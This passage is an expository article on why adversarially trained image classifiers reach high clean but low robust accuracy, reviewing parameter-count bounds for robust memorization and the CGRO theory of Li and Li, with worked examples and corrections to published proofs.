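# Network size as an explanation of high clean and low robust accuracy after adversarial training

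## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap left by adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier return the wrong label. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person barely notices, and the network returns a different label. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on such altered images instead of the originals. Networks trained this way can classify ordinary unseen images well and withstand attacks on nearly all their training images, but attacks on unseen images have often succeeded about half the time. One explanation is that a network of moderate size may have enough parameters to classify ordinary images and resist attacks around each training image, while resisting attacks on unseen images may require vastly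 more.

### Adversarial training

An image is a list of d numbers. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The attacker may replace an input x with any x′ whose distance from x, in a stated norm, is at most the perturbation radius δ. Most of the experiments use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

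Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network, 𝒟 for the distribution of inputs x with their labels y, and L for a loss that is large when the network gives y little weight. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the average runs over the N training examples, and nobody computes the maximum exactly. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball around x and repeats the step

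$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π moves the point back into the ball if it has left. After ten steps or so, the training algorithm updates the weights on the image that PGD has found. When PGD finds a misclassified input, the network has certainly failed there. When PGD finds none, one may still exist, so measured robust accuracies are upper estimates, and figures from different attacks are not strictly comparable.

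### Three error rates

The theory mostly treats two classes, with labels −1 and +1. A classifier is then a real-valued function f, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, work with three quantities. The clean test error is the probability of misclassifying a fresh, unperturbed example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(f(x))\ne y\big]$$

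The robust training error is the share of the N training points with a misclassified input within distance δ:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{S}}(f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\delta}\mathbb{I}\{\mathrm{sgn}(f(x'))\ne y_i\}$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and 𝒮 is the training set. The robust test error applies the same criterion to fresh examples:

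$$\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}\mathbb{I}\{\mathrm{sgn}(f(x'))\ne y\}\Big]$$

The perturbation ball around each input x includes x itself, so robust test error is never below clean test error. The robust generalization gap is robust test error minus robust training error.

A classifier can have zero clean test error and zero robust training error but still have positive robust test error, even in one dimension. Suppose that inputs take only the values 0, 4, 10 and 14, each with probability one quarter, that 0 and 10 carry the label −1, and that 4 and 14 carry +1. Let δ = 1, and let the training set contain only 0 and 4. Take a classifier that starts from −1 on the left and switches label at 2, 9.5 and 12. It labels all four values correctly, so its clean test error is 0. It is constant on the intervals [−1, 1] and [3,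 5] around the training points, so its robust training error is also 0. But an attacker can move the input 10 to 9.2, where the classifier returns +1, so the robust test error is 1/4. Moving the middle switch from 9.5 to 7 would reduce this error to 0 without making the classifier more complicated. Size is therefore no obstacle to robustness in one dimension, and the size argument depends on what happens in high dimension.

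### The puzzle

Li and Li start from CIFAR-10 training curves at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, in which clean test accuracy exceeds 80% but robust test accuracy reaches only about 50%. On the same data set, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports robust accuracy of 100% on the training images, clean test accuracy of 87.3% and robust test accuracy of 45.8%. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean and 3.5% robust test accuracy. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy somewhat and raises robust accuracy considerably, but robust accuracy is much higher on the training images than on new ones.

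The size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the perturbation radius. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, obtained about 90% robust test accuracy with a relatively small gap, while their CIFAR-10 network had 100% robust accuracy on the training set but 47% on the test set. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can go well above 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, with more compute, better-chosen model and data set sizes, and better synthetic training images. It also found that people misclassify many of the perturbed images on which its best network still failed. Results for plain adversarial training on a modest network have hardly improved, though. *Time-Efficient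 Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for ten-step PGD training at 8/255.

Li and Li call the pattern "clean generalization and robust overfitting", or CGRO. In their definition f is a CGRO classifier if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=o(1),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{S}}(f)=o(1),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\Omega(1).$$

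The symbols describe limits as the input dimension d grows. A quantity is o(1) if it falls below every positive threshold once d is large enough, and Ω(1) if it stays above some fixed positive constant for all large d. The definition therefore applies to a sequence of problems and classifiers, one for each dimension, and a single network trained on CIFAR-10, where d is always 3,072, can neither satisfy nor violate it. The network does resemble a CGRO classifier if we treat its clean test error of 13% as vanishing, which is fairly generous, and its robust test error of 54% as constant.

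### Two meanings of "robust overfitting"

Li and Li use "robust overfitting" to mean a large robust generalization gap, as did Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used the term to mean that, past a certain point in training, robust test accuracy falls while the robust training loss keeps improving. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test error rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training, while clean test error barely changed.

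The size argument addresses the gap but does not directly address the late fall. It compares the smallest networks that have certain properties and does not involve training time. A network's parameter count stays the same during training, so a shortage of parameters cannot by itself explain why the network is better at an earlier epoch than at the last. Early stopping avoids the fall but leaves 43.2% robust test error, which still needs explaining.

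### What "size" means

The theorems concern ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative entries with zero. The size of a network is its number of parameters. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and one output has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters, or about three million for CIFAR-10 inputs and m = 1,000. The representation complexity of a property, such as low clean test error, is the size of the smallest network that has it.

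Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. The theory makes a sharper distinction, between polynomial and exponential growth in the dimension d. A polynomial size such as d² quadruples when the dimension doubles, and at d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, it is about 9.4 million, which is an ordinary network size. An exponential size such as 2^d is squared when the dimension doubles, and at d = 3,072 it has 925 digits, which is far too large to build. However, a bound of the form exp(cd) is exponential for every positive c, and with c = 0.001 it is only about 22 at the same dimension. An exponential lower bound describes growth, so it rules out a particular network on a particular data set only if the constant is known and large enough.

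### Separated classes and the existence of a robust classifier

A robust classifier must exist before we can ask how large it has to be. If two inputs of different classes lie within 2δ of each other, their midpoint is within δ of both. A classifier of any size can give the midpoint only one label, so it is not robust on at least one of the two inputs. The theory excludes this case by assuming that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, with ε > δ.

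Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the assumption on four image data sets. For each training image and each test image they found the nearest training image of another class in ℓ∞ distance, by exact search. The smallest distances were these:

| Data set | Attack radius δ | 2δ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
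|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.21 is a distance between classes, which corresponds to 2ε (ε is about 0.106), so it should be compared with 2δ = 0.062. It is more than three times as large. The distance for SVHN exceeds 2δ by a smaller margin, and only after Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with two different labels. They removed a handful of images from Restricted ImageNet for similar reasons.

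These are distances within finite samples, whereas the theorems need separation between all the inputs the distribution can produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. Some further caution is warranted because, when they assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random as a control, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still 0.125, twice what the attack radius requires. Much of the separation on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from any two photographs being far apart in pixel space, whatever their classes.

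Granted separation, a robust classifier is easy to write down. Let A be the set of all inputs with label +1 and B the set of all inputs with label −1, and let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Li and colleagues use the function

$$f^{*}(x)=\frac{d(x,B)-d(x,A)}{d(x,A)+d(x,B)},$$

which is positive wherever A is nearer and negative wherever B is nearer. Take any x in A and let an attacker move it to x′, at most δ away. Then d(x′, A) ≤ δ, because x itself is in A. Every point b of B is at least 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 2ε − δ from x′. Since ε > δ, that is more than δ. Hence d(x′, B) > d(x′, A), f*(x′) is positive, and the label is still correct. The same reasoning with the sets exchanged covers B. The robust test error of f* is zero for every distribution on A and B. (At ε = δ exactly, x′ could fall halfway between the classes and f* could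 be zero, which is why the inequality has to be strict.) The function is also smooth in a useful sense, since it changes by at most 1/ε per unit of distance. In the one-dimensional example above, f* changes sign at 2, 7 and 12, and so yields the repaired classifier.

Yang and colleagues concluded from separation that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and attributed the conflict seen in practice to existing training methods. As a proof of concept, they trained a standard network with access to the CIFAR-10 test set, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on that set. Li and colleagues accept that a robust classifier exists but question whether a network of reasonable size can approximate it. Evaluating f* requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and the formula does not show how many parameters a network would need to do this. The proof of concept does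 not answer that question, because robustness around a finite list of known images is a weaker property than robustness on the whole distribution.

The size argument rests on this difference and combines three claims about how large a network must be. Li and Li assume, in line with common experience, that a network with polynomially many parameters achieves vanishing clean test error. Robust memorization, meaning the correct label throughout the δ-ball around every training point, takes only about Nd more parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For some separated distributions, however, robust generalization requires exponential size, and every smaller network has a robust test error above a fixed constant. Li and Li infer that this difference in required size "may lead" adversarial training to a CGRO classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues had instead taken the perfect robust fit on CIFAR-10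 as a sign that the networks were expressive enough. But if robust memorization takes as few parameters as Li and Li claim, a network far too small to be robust on unseen images could produce the same perfect fit.

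## How many parameters it takes to fit the training points robustly

A network memorizes a training set if it returns the right label at every training point. It memorizes the set robustly if it also returns that label everywhere in the δ-ball around each point. The number of extra parameters this takes depends mainly on ρ = δ/ε, where δ is the perturbation radius and ε is half the distance between the classes. The balls are single points at ρ = 0 and grow with ρ until, near ρ = 1, balls of different classes almost touch.

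### Memorization without perturbations

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network with about √N + d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can fit any labels on N training points, though not necessarily robustly. The result assumes that the inputs have bounded norm and that no two are too close. The network is only 12 units wide but about √N layers deep.

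The construction uses fewer parameters than points because each weight stores many labels. The first layers map the inputs to well-spaced numbers on a line. The construction divides these numbers into about √N groups of about √N each, and encodes each group's rounded positions and labels in the binary digits of two very long integers. Later layers select the integers for the input's group, read the stored positions one by one, and return the label for the matching position.

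With so few parameters, each weight needs about √N bits of precision. P weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(Pb) settings, while N points have 2^N possible labelings, so Pb must be at least N for the network to fit every labeling. The CIFAR-10 training set has N = 50,000 points, so √N is only about 224, but a network with ordinary 32-bit weights needs at least 1,563 parameters to fit every labeling.

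Even with unlimited precision, √N is the best possible rate up to logarithms, because of a bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with P parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order P², so memorizing every labeling of N points requires P of order √N or more. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) showed that width can replace depth, as long as their product stays near √N (for fixed d and up to logarithms). It leaves open whether gradient descent can find such small networks.

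Such constructions are fragile because mapping high-dimensional inputs to a line can make the images of different balls overlap. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proved that this fragility is unavoidable for narrow networks. At any fixed width below d, the largest ratio ρ that a network can guarantee for every data set falls towards zero as N grows, regardless of depth.

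### A bump around each positive training point

Li and colleagues gave a construction that does withstand perturbations. Suppose that the N training points lie in the unit ball of the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, that the classes are 2ε apart for a constant ε < 1/2, and that δ < ε/2. Then some ReLU network with at most

$$O\big(Nd\log(d/\delta)+N\,\mathrm{polylog}(N/\delta)\big)$$

parameters has zero robust training error. Here polylog stands for a fixed power of the logarithm, and the count covers only nonzero weights.

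The proof builds a small subnetwork ψᵢ, a "bump", for each training point xᵢ with label +1. The bump is high within distance δ of xᵢ and almost zero beyond some larger distance R. The printed proof does not define R, but R = 2ε − δ works because, by the triangle inequality, an input within δ of a negative training point is at least 2ε − δ from every positive one. Since δ < ε/2, this R is more than 3δ, so the bump has a distance of more than 2δ over which to fall from high to almost zero.

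For the ℓ2 norm the proof has four steps.

1. **Approximate the distance.** The squared distance from x to xᵢ is a sum of d squares, and small ReLU networks approximate squares very efficiently. With O(d log(d/τ)) parameters, a network φ computes the squared distance to within an error τ. Its output is at most δ² + τ near xᵢ and at least R² − τ far from it.
2. **Stretch the difference.** The next layers raise φ to a power m and multiply by a constant C, so that Cφᵐ is at most 1/4 near xᵢ and at least 4N far from it. With τ = Rδ(R − δ)/(R + δ), the ratio of R² − τ to δ² + τ is exactly R/δ. A power m of about log(32N)/log(R/δ) is therefore enough, and for N = 50,000 it is at most 14. (The paper prints m = log(32Nδ/R), which does not satisfy the proof's own inequality in general and is probably a slip.)
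3. **Take a reciprocal.** The bump ψᵢ approximates 1/(1 + Cφᵐ) to within 1/(4N). Near xᵢ the exact value is at least 4/5, so ψᵢ exceeds 3/4 once N is at least 5. Far from xᵢ the exact value is at most 1/(4N + 1), so ψᵢ is below 1/(2N).
4. **Add the bumps.** The classifier is

$$f(x)=4\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\psi_i(x)-\frac52 .$$

The function f has the correct sign within δ of every training point. If x′ is within δ of a positive training point, that point's bump exceeds 3/4 and the other bumps are nonnegative, so f(x′) > 3 − 5/2 = 1/2. If x′ is within δ of a negative training point, each of the at most N bumps is below 1/(2N), so their sum is below 1/2 and f(x′) < 2 − 5/2 = −1/2.

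Each bump takes about d parameters times a logarithm to compute the distance, plus a power of log(N/δ) for the other steps. There are at most N bumps. The resulting classifier is useless on new data, since it returns −1 for any input far from all the positive training points. Li and Li therefore add the robust fit to a classifier that is already accurate on clean data.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Li and colleagues compute the distance exactly with O(d) parameters and keep the remaining steps. A simpler bump is available in this case:

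$$b_i(x)=\sigma\Big(1-\frac{1}{R-\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big[\sigma(x_j-x_{ij}-\delta)+\sigma(x_{ij}-x_j-\delta)\big]\Big)$$

The terms in square brackets measure how far coordinate j has moved beyond δ. Inside the δ-ball they are all zero, so the bump equals 1. At distance R or more, at least one coordinate has moved beyond δ by at least R − δ, so the bump equals 0. The sum of these bumps over the positive points, minus 1/2, is a robust memorizer with about 6d parameters per point and no logarithmic factors. It works for every δ < ε, because it requires only R > δ.

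### A lower bound from VC dimension

Li and colleagues also state a lower bound of order √(Nd), which they take from a theorem on VC dimension in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019). *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) proves the bound and specifies the radii for which it holds. The proof shows that if a class of networks can robustly memorize any two points at a large enough radius, it can also label many other points in every possible way.

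Take the first k unit vectors e₁, …, e_k, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and give them arbitrary labels yⱼ = ±1. Now choose two training points

$$x_+=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j e_j,\qquad x_-=-x_+,$$

with labels +1 and −1. They are 2√k apart in the ℓ2 norm, so ε = √k. If yⱼ = +1, then eⱼ agrees with x₊ in coordinate j and differs from it by 1 in each of the other k − 1 coordinates, so its distance from x₊ is √(k − 1). If yⱼ = −1, the same holds for x₋. A network that is robust up to radius √(k − 1) around the two training points must therefore give every eⱼ its chosen label, and this works for all 2^k choices. (The points lie on the edge of the balls, where the continuity of the network fixes the label.)

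The required ratio is ρ = √(k − 1)/√k = √(1 − 1/k). With N/2 such pairs placed far apart, N training points force the class to label about kN/2 points in every possible way. Since the VC dimension is at most of order P², it follows that

$$P=\Omega\Big(\sqrt{N/(1-\rho^2)}\Big)\quad\text{for }\rho\le\sqrt{1-1/d},$$

and the bound reaches √(Nd) at the upper end of this range. For d = 3,072 that end is ρ = 0.9998. At ρ = 1/2 the bound is only about 15% above its value at ρ = 0, so it is still of order √N.

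Li and colleagues present √(Nd) as a lower bound "in the same setting" as their upper bound of roughly Nd. But the theorem they cite for the lower bound concerns ℓ2 balls that nearly touch, while their construction for the upper bound assumes ρ < 1/2. The two bounds therefore do not give a range for the number of parameters needed at any one radius. Without a bound on precision, the VC argument also cannot give a lower bound above √(Nd), because each pair of training points forces arbitrary labels on at most d others.

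### How the cost grows with the radius

Kim and colleagues also obtained upper bounds for all 0 < ρ < 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the d parameters that any network needs to read its input. The last column gives the ranges for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Range of ρ | Sufficient, counting every matrix entry | Sufficient, counting nonzero entries only | Range for CIFAR-10's N and d |
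|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | √N | up to 0.00000007 |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), with a small error | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), with a small error | up to 0.0036 |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ | N d ρ² | 0.0036 to 1 |

In the first row, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors, but the radius is far too small to matter in practice. The network projects the data to about log N dimensions, divides that space into a grid so that each ball falls inside one cell, and memorizes the cell numbers using the method of Vardi and colleagues.

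The second row's result is weaker than zero robust training error. Larger balls cross the cell boundaries, where a ReLU network cannot jump from one cell number to the next because its output is continuous. Kim and colleagues can make the misclassified share of each ball's volume as small as they like, but not zero, and an attacker searches for those misclassified points. Threshold units can jump, so networks that use them remove the error with the same number of parameters.

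The third row covers most attacks of interest. An orthogonal projection from d to m dimensions does not enlarge the balls, but it can shrink the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d). The projected balls stay apart if ρ is at most (2/5)√(m/d), so m must grow in proportion to ρ²d. A network of width m and depth about N has about Nm² matrix entries, or Nd²ρ⁴. Most of these entries are zero, and counting only the nonzero ones gives about Nm, or Ndρ². This difference in counting explains why Li and colleagues' bound of Nd can look better than a later bound of Nd².

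On the other side, Kim and colleagues prove that some data sets require

$$P=\Omega\Big((\rho^2\min\{N,d\}+1)\,d+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt N\Big)$$

parameters, zeros included. The second term is the VC bound, and the first comes from a bound on width. Upper and lower bounds match only for the very small ratios in the first row. At ρ = 1/2 and CIFAR-10's N and d, the leading terms are about 2.4 million from below and 29 billion from above, a factor of 12,500. If only nonzero entries count, the first term of the lower bound drops out, and about 260 from below faces 38 million from above.

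The results are less complete for the ℓ∞ norm, which most attacks on CIFAR-10 use. An ℓ∞ ball of radius δ fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius δ√d, so Kim and colleagues extend their upper bounds by replacing ρ with ρ√d. The extension covers only ρ < 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. (Their summary table gives an exponent of 2 for the largest radii, but the theorem and its proof give 4.) Yang and colleagues' measurements put the actual ρ at 0.031/0.106, or about 0.29, which is too large for the extension but is covered by Li and colleagues' theorem.

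### How wide the network must be

The bound on width has a short proof. Take the d unit vectors as one class and the origin as the other, so that ε = 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm. If the first hidden layer has m < d units, its weight matrix maps a subspace of at least d − m dimensions to zero, so two inputs that differ by a vector in this subspace give the same output. At least one of these unit vectors lies within √(m/d) of the subspace. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), some input in the ball around that unit vector gives the same output as some input in the ball around the origin, although the two need different labels. Hence m must be at least ρ²d, however deep the network is.

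According to Kim and colleagues, *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) had already shown that robust memorization in the ℓ∞ norm requires width d when ρ is at least 0.8 and N > d. Kim and colleagues lower the threshold to ρ > 1/2 and drop the condition on N, though the required width is N − 1 when N ≤ d. Yu, Gao and Zhang also showed that width of order d is enough at every ρ < 1, with a depth of about N.

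These results seem to conflict with the title of Egosi and colleagues' paper, which states that logarithmic width suffices. Their guarantee covers radii that do not shrink as N grows but do shrink with the dimension d, roughly like 1/√d in the ℓ2 norm. At such small ratios, ρ²d is at most a constant. Their matching lower bound excludes width k only if ρ exceeds 4832·N^(−2/k). The constant is so large that, for N = 50,000, this is possible only for widths 1 and 2.

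### The numbers for CIFAR-10

A common network in adversarial training experiments is WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design. A layer-by-layer count gives it 46.2 million parameters. The bounds compare with this as follows:

| Quantity | Value for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|
| √N | 224 |
| √(Nd) | 12,394 |
| First-layer weights required by the width bound, ℓ∞, ρ = 0.29 | about 0.8 million |
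| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million |
| Nd | 153.6 million |
| 6Nd, the simple ℓ∞ bumps on every training point | 922 million |

The network has about 3,700 times as many parameters as √(Nd) and 0.3 times as many as Nd. Neither ratio shows whether it can fit the training set robustly, because both expressions leave out constant factors. If the constant in front of Nd were 0.3, the network would be just large enough for the guarantee, but with the constant 6 of the simple bumps it is 20 times too small. "Roughly Nd" also leaves out a logarithmic term that is far larger than Nd at this scale. Li and colleagues' proof allows log⁷(N/δ) parameters per training point for the power and the reciprocal, which at δ = 0.031 is about 120 million, or some 40,000 times d.

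Finite precision raises the lower bound for large radii. At ρ close to 1 in the ℓ2 norm, a class of networks that can robustly memorize any N points can label about Nd/2 points in every possible way. By the same count of weight settings as before, this takes at least Nd/64 parameters, or 2.4 million, with 32-bit weights. This bound is much closer to Nd than √(Nd) is, but still well below the WideResNet's parameter count.

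These bounds are for the worst case. The upper bounds hold for every separated data set and the lower bounds for specially built ones, so CIFAR-10 may be much easier to fit. If a hyperplane separates two classes and every training point is more than δ away from it, d + 1 parameters fit the set robustly, whatever N is. The theorems also assume fully connected networks, while convolutional networks can be wide with far fewer parameters. The first layer of a WideResNet-34-10 computes 16,384 values from 432 weights, so it easily meets the width requirement without the 0.8 million parameters that a fully connected layer would need.

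The construction shows that the number of parameters needed for robust memorization is polynomial in the number of images and pixels. Even at 6Nd, CIFAR-10 takes fewer than a billion parameters, and a network of that size can be built. Doubling either the images or the pixels only doubles the count.

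## A small classifier that is accurate on clean data and robust only near training points

A robust memorizer need not classify new images correctly. Li and Li (2023), in *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, the first version of their ICML 2025 paper, combined robust memorization with clean accuracy by patching an existing classifier. They take a classifier g that is accurate on clean data and overwrite its output inside the δ-ball around each training point. If Bᵢ is the δ-ball around the training point xᵢ with label yᵢ, the patched classifier is

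$$f(x)=g(x)\Big(1-\mathbb{I}\{x\in B_1\cup\dots\cup B_N\}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\mathbb{I}\{x\in B_i\}.$$

f equals g outside the balls, and inside each ball it has the sign of that ball's training label. Lemma 4.5 of the 2025 version states that f is a CGRO classifier. Theorem 4.4 states that some ReLU network with poly(d) + Õ(Nd) parameters is also a CGRO classifier, where poly(d) is the size of g and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

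### An example with four training points

Let δ = 1, and let eight inputs on a line be equally likely. The clean classifier g returns −3 on the far left and switches between −3 and +3 at 3.5, 8.5, 12.5, 16.5, 20.5 and 24.5. The training points are 4, 5.5, 9 and 17.

| Input | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | − | + | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Training point | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
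| Attack on g succeeds | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attack on f succeeds | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

f is −3 to the left of 3, where the ball around 4 begins. From 3 to 6.5 it is +1, except between 4.5 and 5, where the balls around 4 and 5.5 overlap and the sum is +2. It is +3 from 6.5 to 8 and −1 from 8 to 10. Beyond 10, it equals g except between 16 and 18, where it is −1.

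Patching has moved three of the six switches half a unit to the left, away from the training points 4, 9 and 17. The other three are still within δ of the unseen inputs 13, 21 and 25. Clean test error and robust training error are both zero, and robust test error has fallen from 3/4 to 3/8.

### Replacing the indicators with ReLU units

Because ReLU networks are continuous, they cannot reproduce the jumps of the indicators. Li and Li give the proof for the ℓ2 norm. They rewrite the patched classifier as

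$$f(x)=g(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-g(x)\big)\,\mathbb{I}\{\|x-x_i\|_2^2\le\delta^2\}$$

and replace its parts as follows.

1. As in the bumps, a subnetwork with O(d log(d/τ)) parameters computes the squared distance to within an error τ.
2. A ramp replaces the indicator. Choose a radius R > δ, and set a = δ² + τ and b = R² − τ, with τ small enough that a < b. The function r(z) = [σ(b − z) − σ(a − z)]/(b − a) uses two ReLU units. It equals 1 for z ≤ a, equals 0 for z ≥ b, and falls in a straight line between them. (The paper prints thresholds for the distance itself, although the subnetwork computes its square.)
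3. A multiplication subnetwork, which Li and Li take from Yarotsky's work on function approximation, multiplies the ramp by yᵢ − g(x). It needs only about log²(1/τ) parameters for factors of bounded size, and its output is exactly zero whenever one factor is zero.

The network evaluates g once and repeats the three steps for each training point, so it has poly(d) + Õ(Nd) parameters. The ramp takes fewer parameters to compute than the power and reciprocal in the bumps of Li and colleagues. Unlike those bumps, it is exactly zero beyond R, so distant training points contribute nothing.

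### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that all inputs lie in a bounded region, which the proof takes to be the cube [0, 1]^d. Images satisfy this once their pixel values are scaled to [0, 1]. The proof needs a bounded region because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can approximate the squaring function closely only over a limited range.

It also assumes that the classes are more than 2δ apart, so no point lies in two training balls with opposite labels and the patches never conflict. A clean input also never falls inside a training ball of the other class, so patching can change its output only to the correct label, and f makes no more clean errors than g. The clean-accuracy argument requires a distance of only δ between test and training inputs of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance that Yang and colleagues measured is about seven times the attack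 radius.

The remaining assumption is that g has polynomial size and classifies clean data correctly, but that an attacker can fool it on a constant share of inputs. This matches experience with ordinary training, but the theorem then assumes the vulnerability it might seem to explain. If g were robust, f would be robust too. The theorem shows that a classifier of moderate size can fit its training set robustly and still be vulnerable, not that every classifier of that size is vulnerable. In the one-dimensional example, moving the other three switches half a unit to the left as well would make f robust on every input without adding any switches.

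### Overlapping balls

Li and Li describe all the training balls as disjoint, but separation guarantees this only for balls of different classes. Two photographs of the same class may be less than 2δ apart. The first formula for f still works when balls of one class overlap, because they only add labels of the same sign. The rewritten formula behind the network can fail. At x = 4.75 in the example, g is +3 and two positive balls overlap, so the rewritten formula gives 3 + 2(1 − 3) = −1. The network would return the wrong label at a point within δ of two training points.

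The paper does not discuss this case, but it is easy to fix. With k overlapping balls of label +1, the rewritten formula equals k − (k − 1)g(x), which is at least 1 whenever g(x) ≤ 1. Clipping g to [−1, 1] first is therefore enough, and this takes two ReLU units. One can also take the maximum of the ramps within each class, or cap their sum at 1, so that several balls count as one.

### Jumps and values near zero

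According to the proof in the latest version of the paper, some ReLU network h satisfies |h − f| = o(1) at every input in the cube. This is impossible when f has large jumps, because h is continuous. In the example, f jumps from −3 to +1 at x = 3, so every continuous function differs from f by at least 2 somewhere close to that point. The ramps make h close to f only outside the shells between distances δ and R.

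A close approximation is also not quite enough for the theorem, because classification depends on the sign. If f(x) = 0.001 and the approximation error is 0.01, the network may return the opposite label. The clean classifier only has to be positive on positive inputs, so its output there may be very close to zero. This is harmless far from the training points, where the multiplication subnetworks return exactly zero and h equals g. In a shell, however, a small multiplication error could make a correct clean prediction wrong.

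Both problems disappear if the network adds the patches instead of multiplying. The following version is not in the paper, but it uses the same ingredients:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{clip}(g(x))+2\min\Big\{1,\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}b_i(x)\Big\}-2\min\Big\{1,\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}b_i(x)\Big\}$$

Here clip restricts g to [−1, 1], and each bᵢ is a bump that equals 1 within δ of xᵢ and 0 beyond R, where δ < R ≤ 2ε − δ. At a point within δ of a positive training point, the capped positive sum equals 1, and every negative bump is zero because the negative training points are at least 2ε − δ away. So h is at least −1 + 2 = 1 there. At a clean positive input, the negative bumps are also zero and the positive ones can only raise the output, so h is positive if g is. The negative class works the same way, and no step requires h to be close to f.

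For the ℓ∞ norm, the simple bumps with about 6d parameters each are exact, so the patches add about 6Nd parameters to g, with no logarithmic factors. Li and Li's ICML abstract gives the number of extra parameters as O(Nd), although their theorem has Õ(Nd). With these bumps, the O(Nd) bound holds for ℓ∞, even for unbounded inputs.

### A distribution on two points

A CGRO classifier must also have robust test error bounded away from zero. The proof contains no argument for this part, only the statement that the CGRO property is "easy to check". A distribution on two points shows that this condition can fail.

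Let a and b be equally likely inputs with labels +1 and −1. Their first coordinates x₁ are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, and all their other coordinates are 0.5. Let δ = 0.1. The inputs are bounded, and the classes are 0.6 apart. The clean classifier g(x) = 0.25 − x₁ labels both inputs correctly, but an attacker can move a to x₁ = 0.3, where g is negative. The robust test error of g is 1/2, so all the assumptions hold in every dimension.

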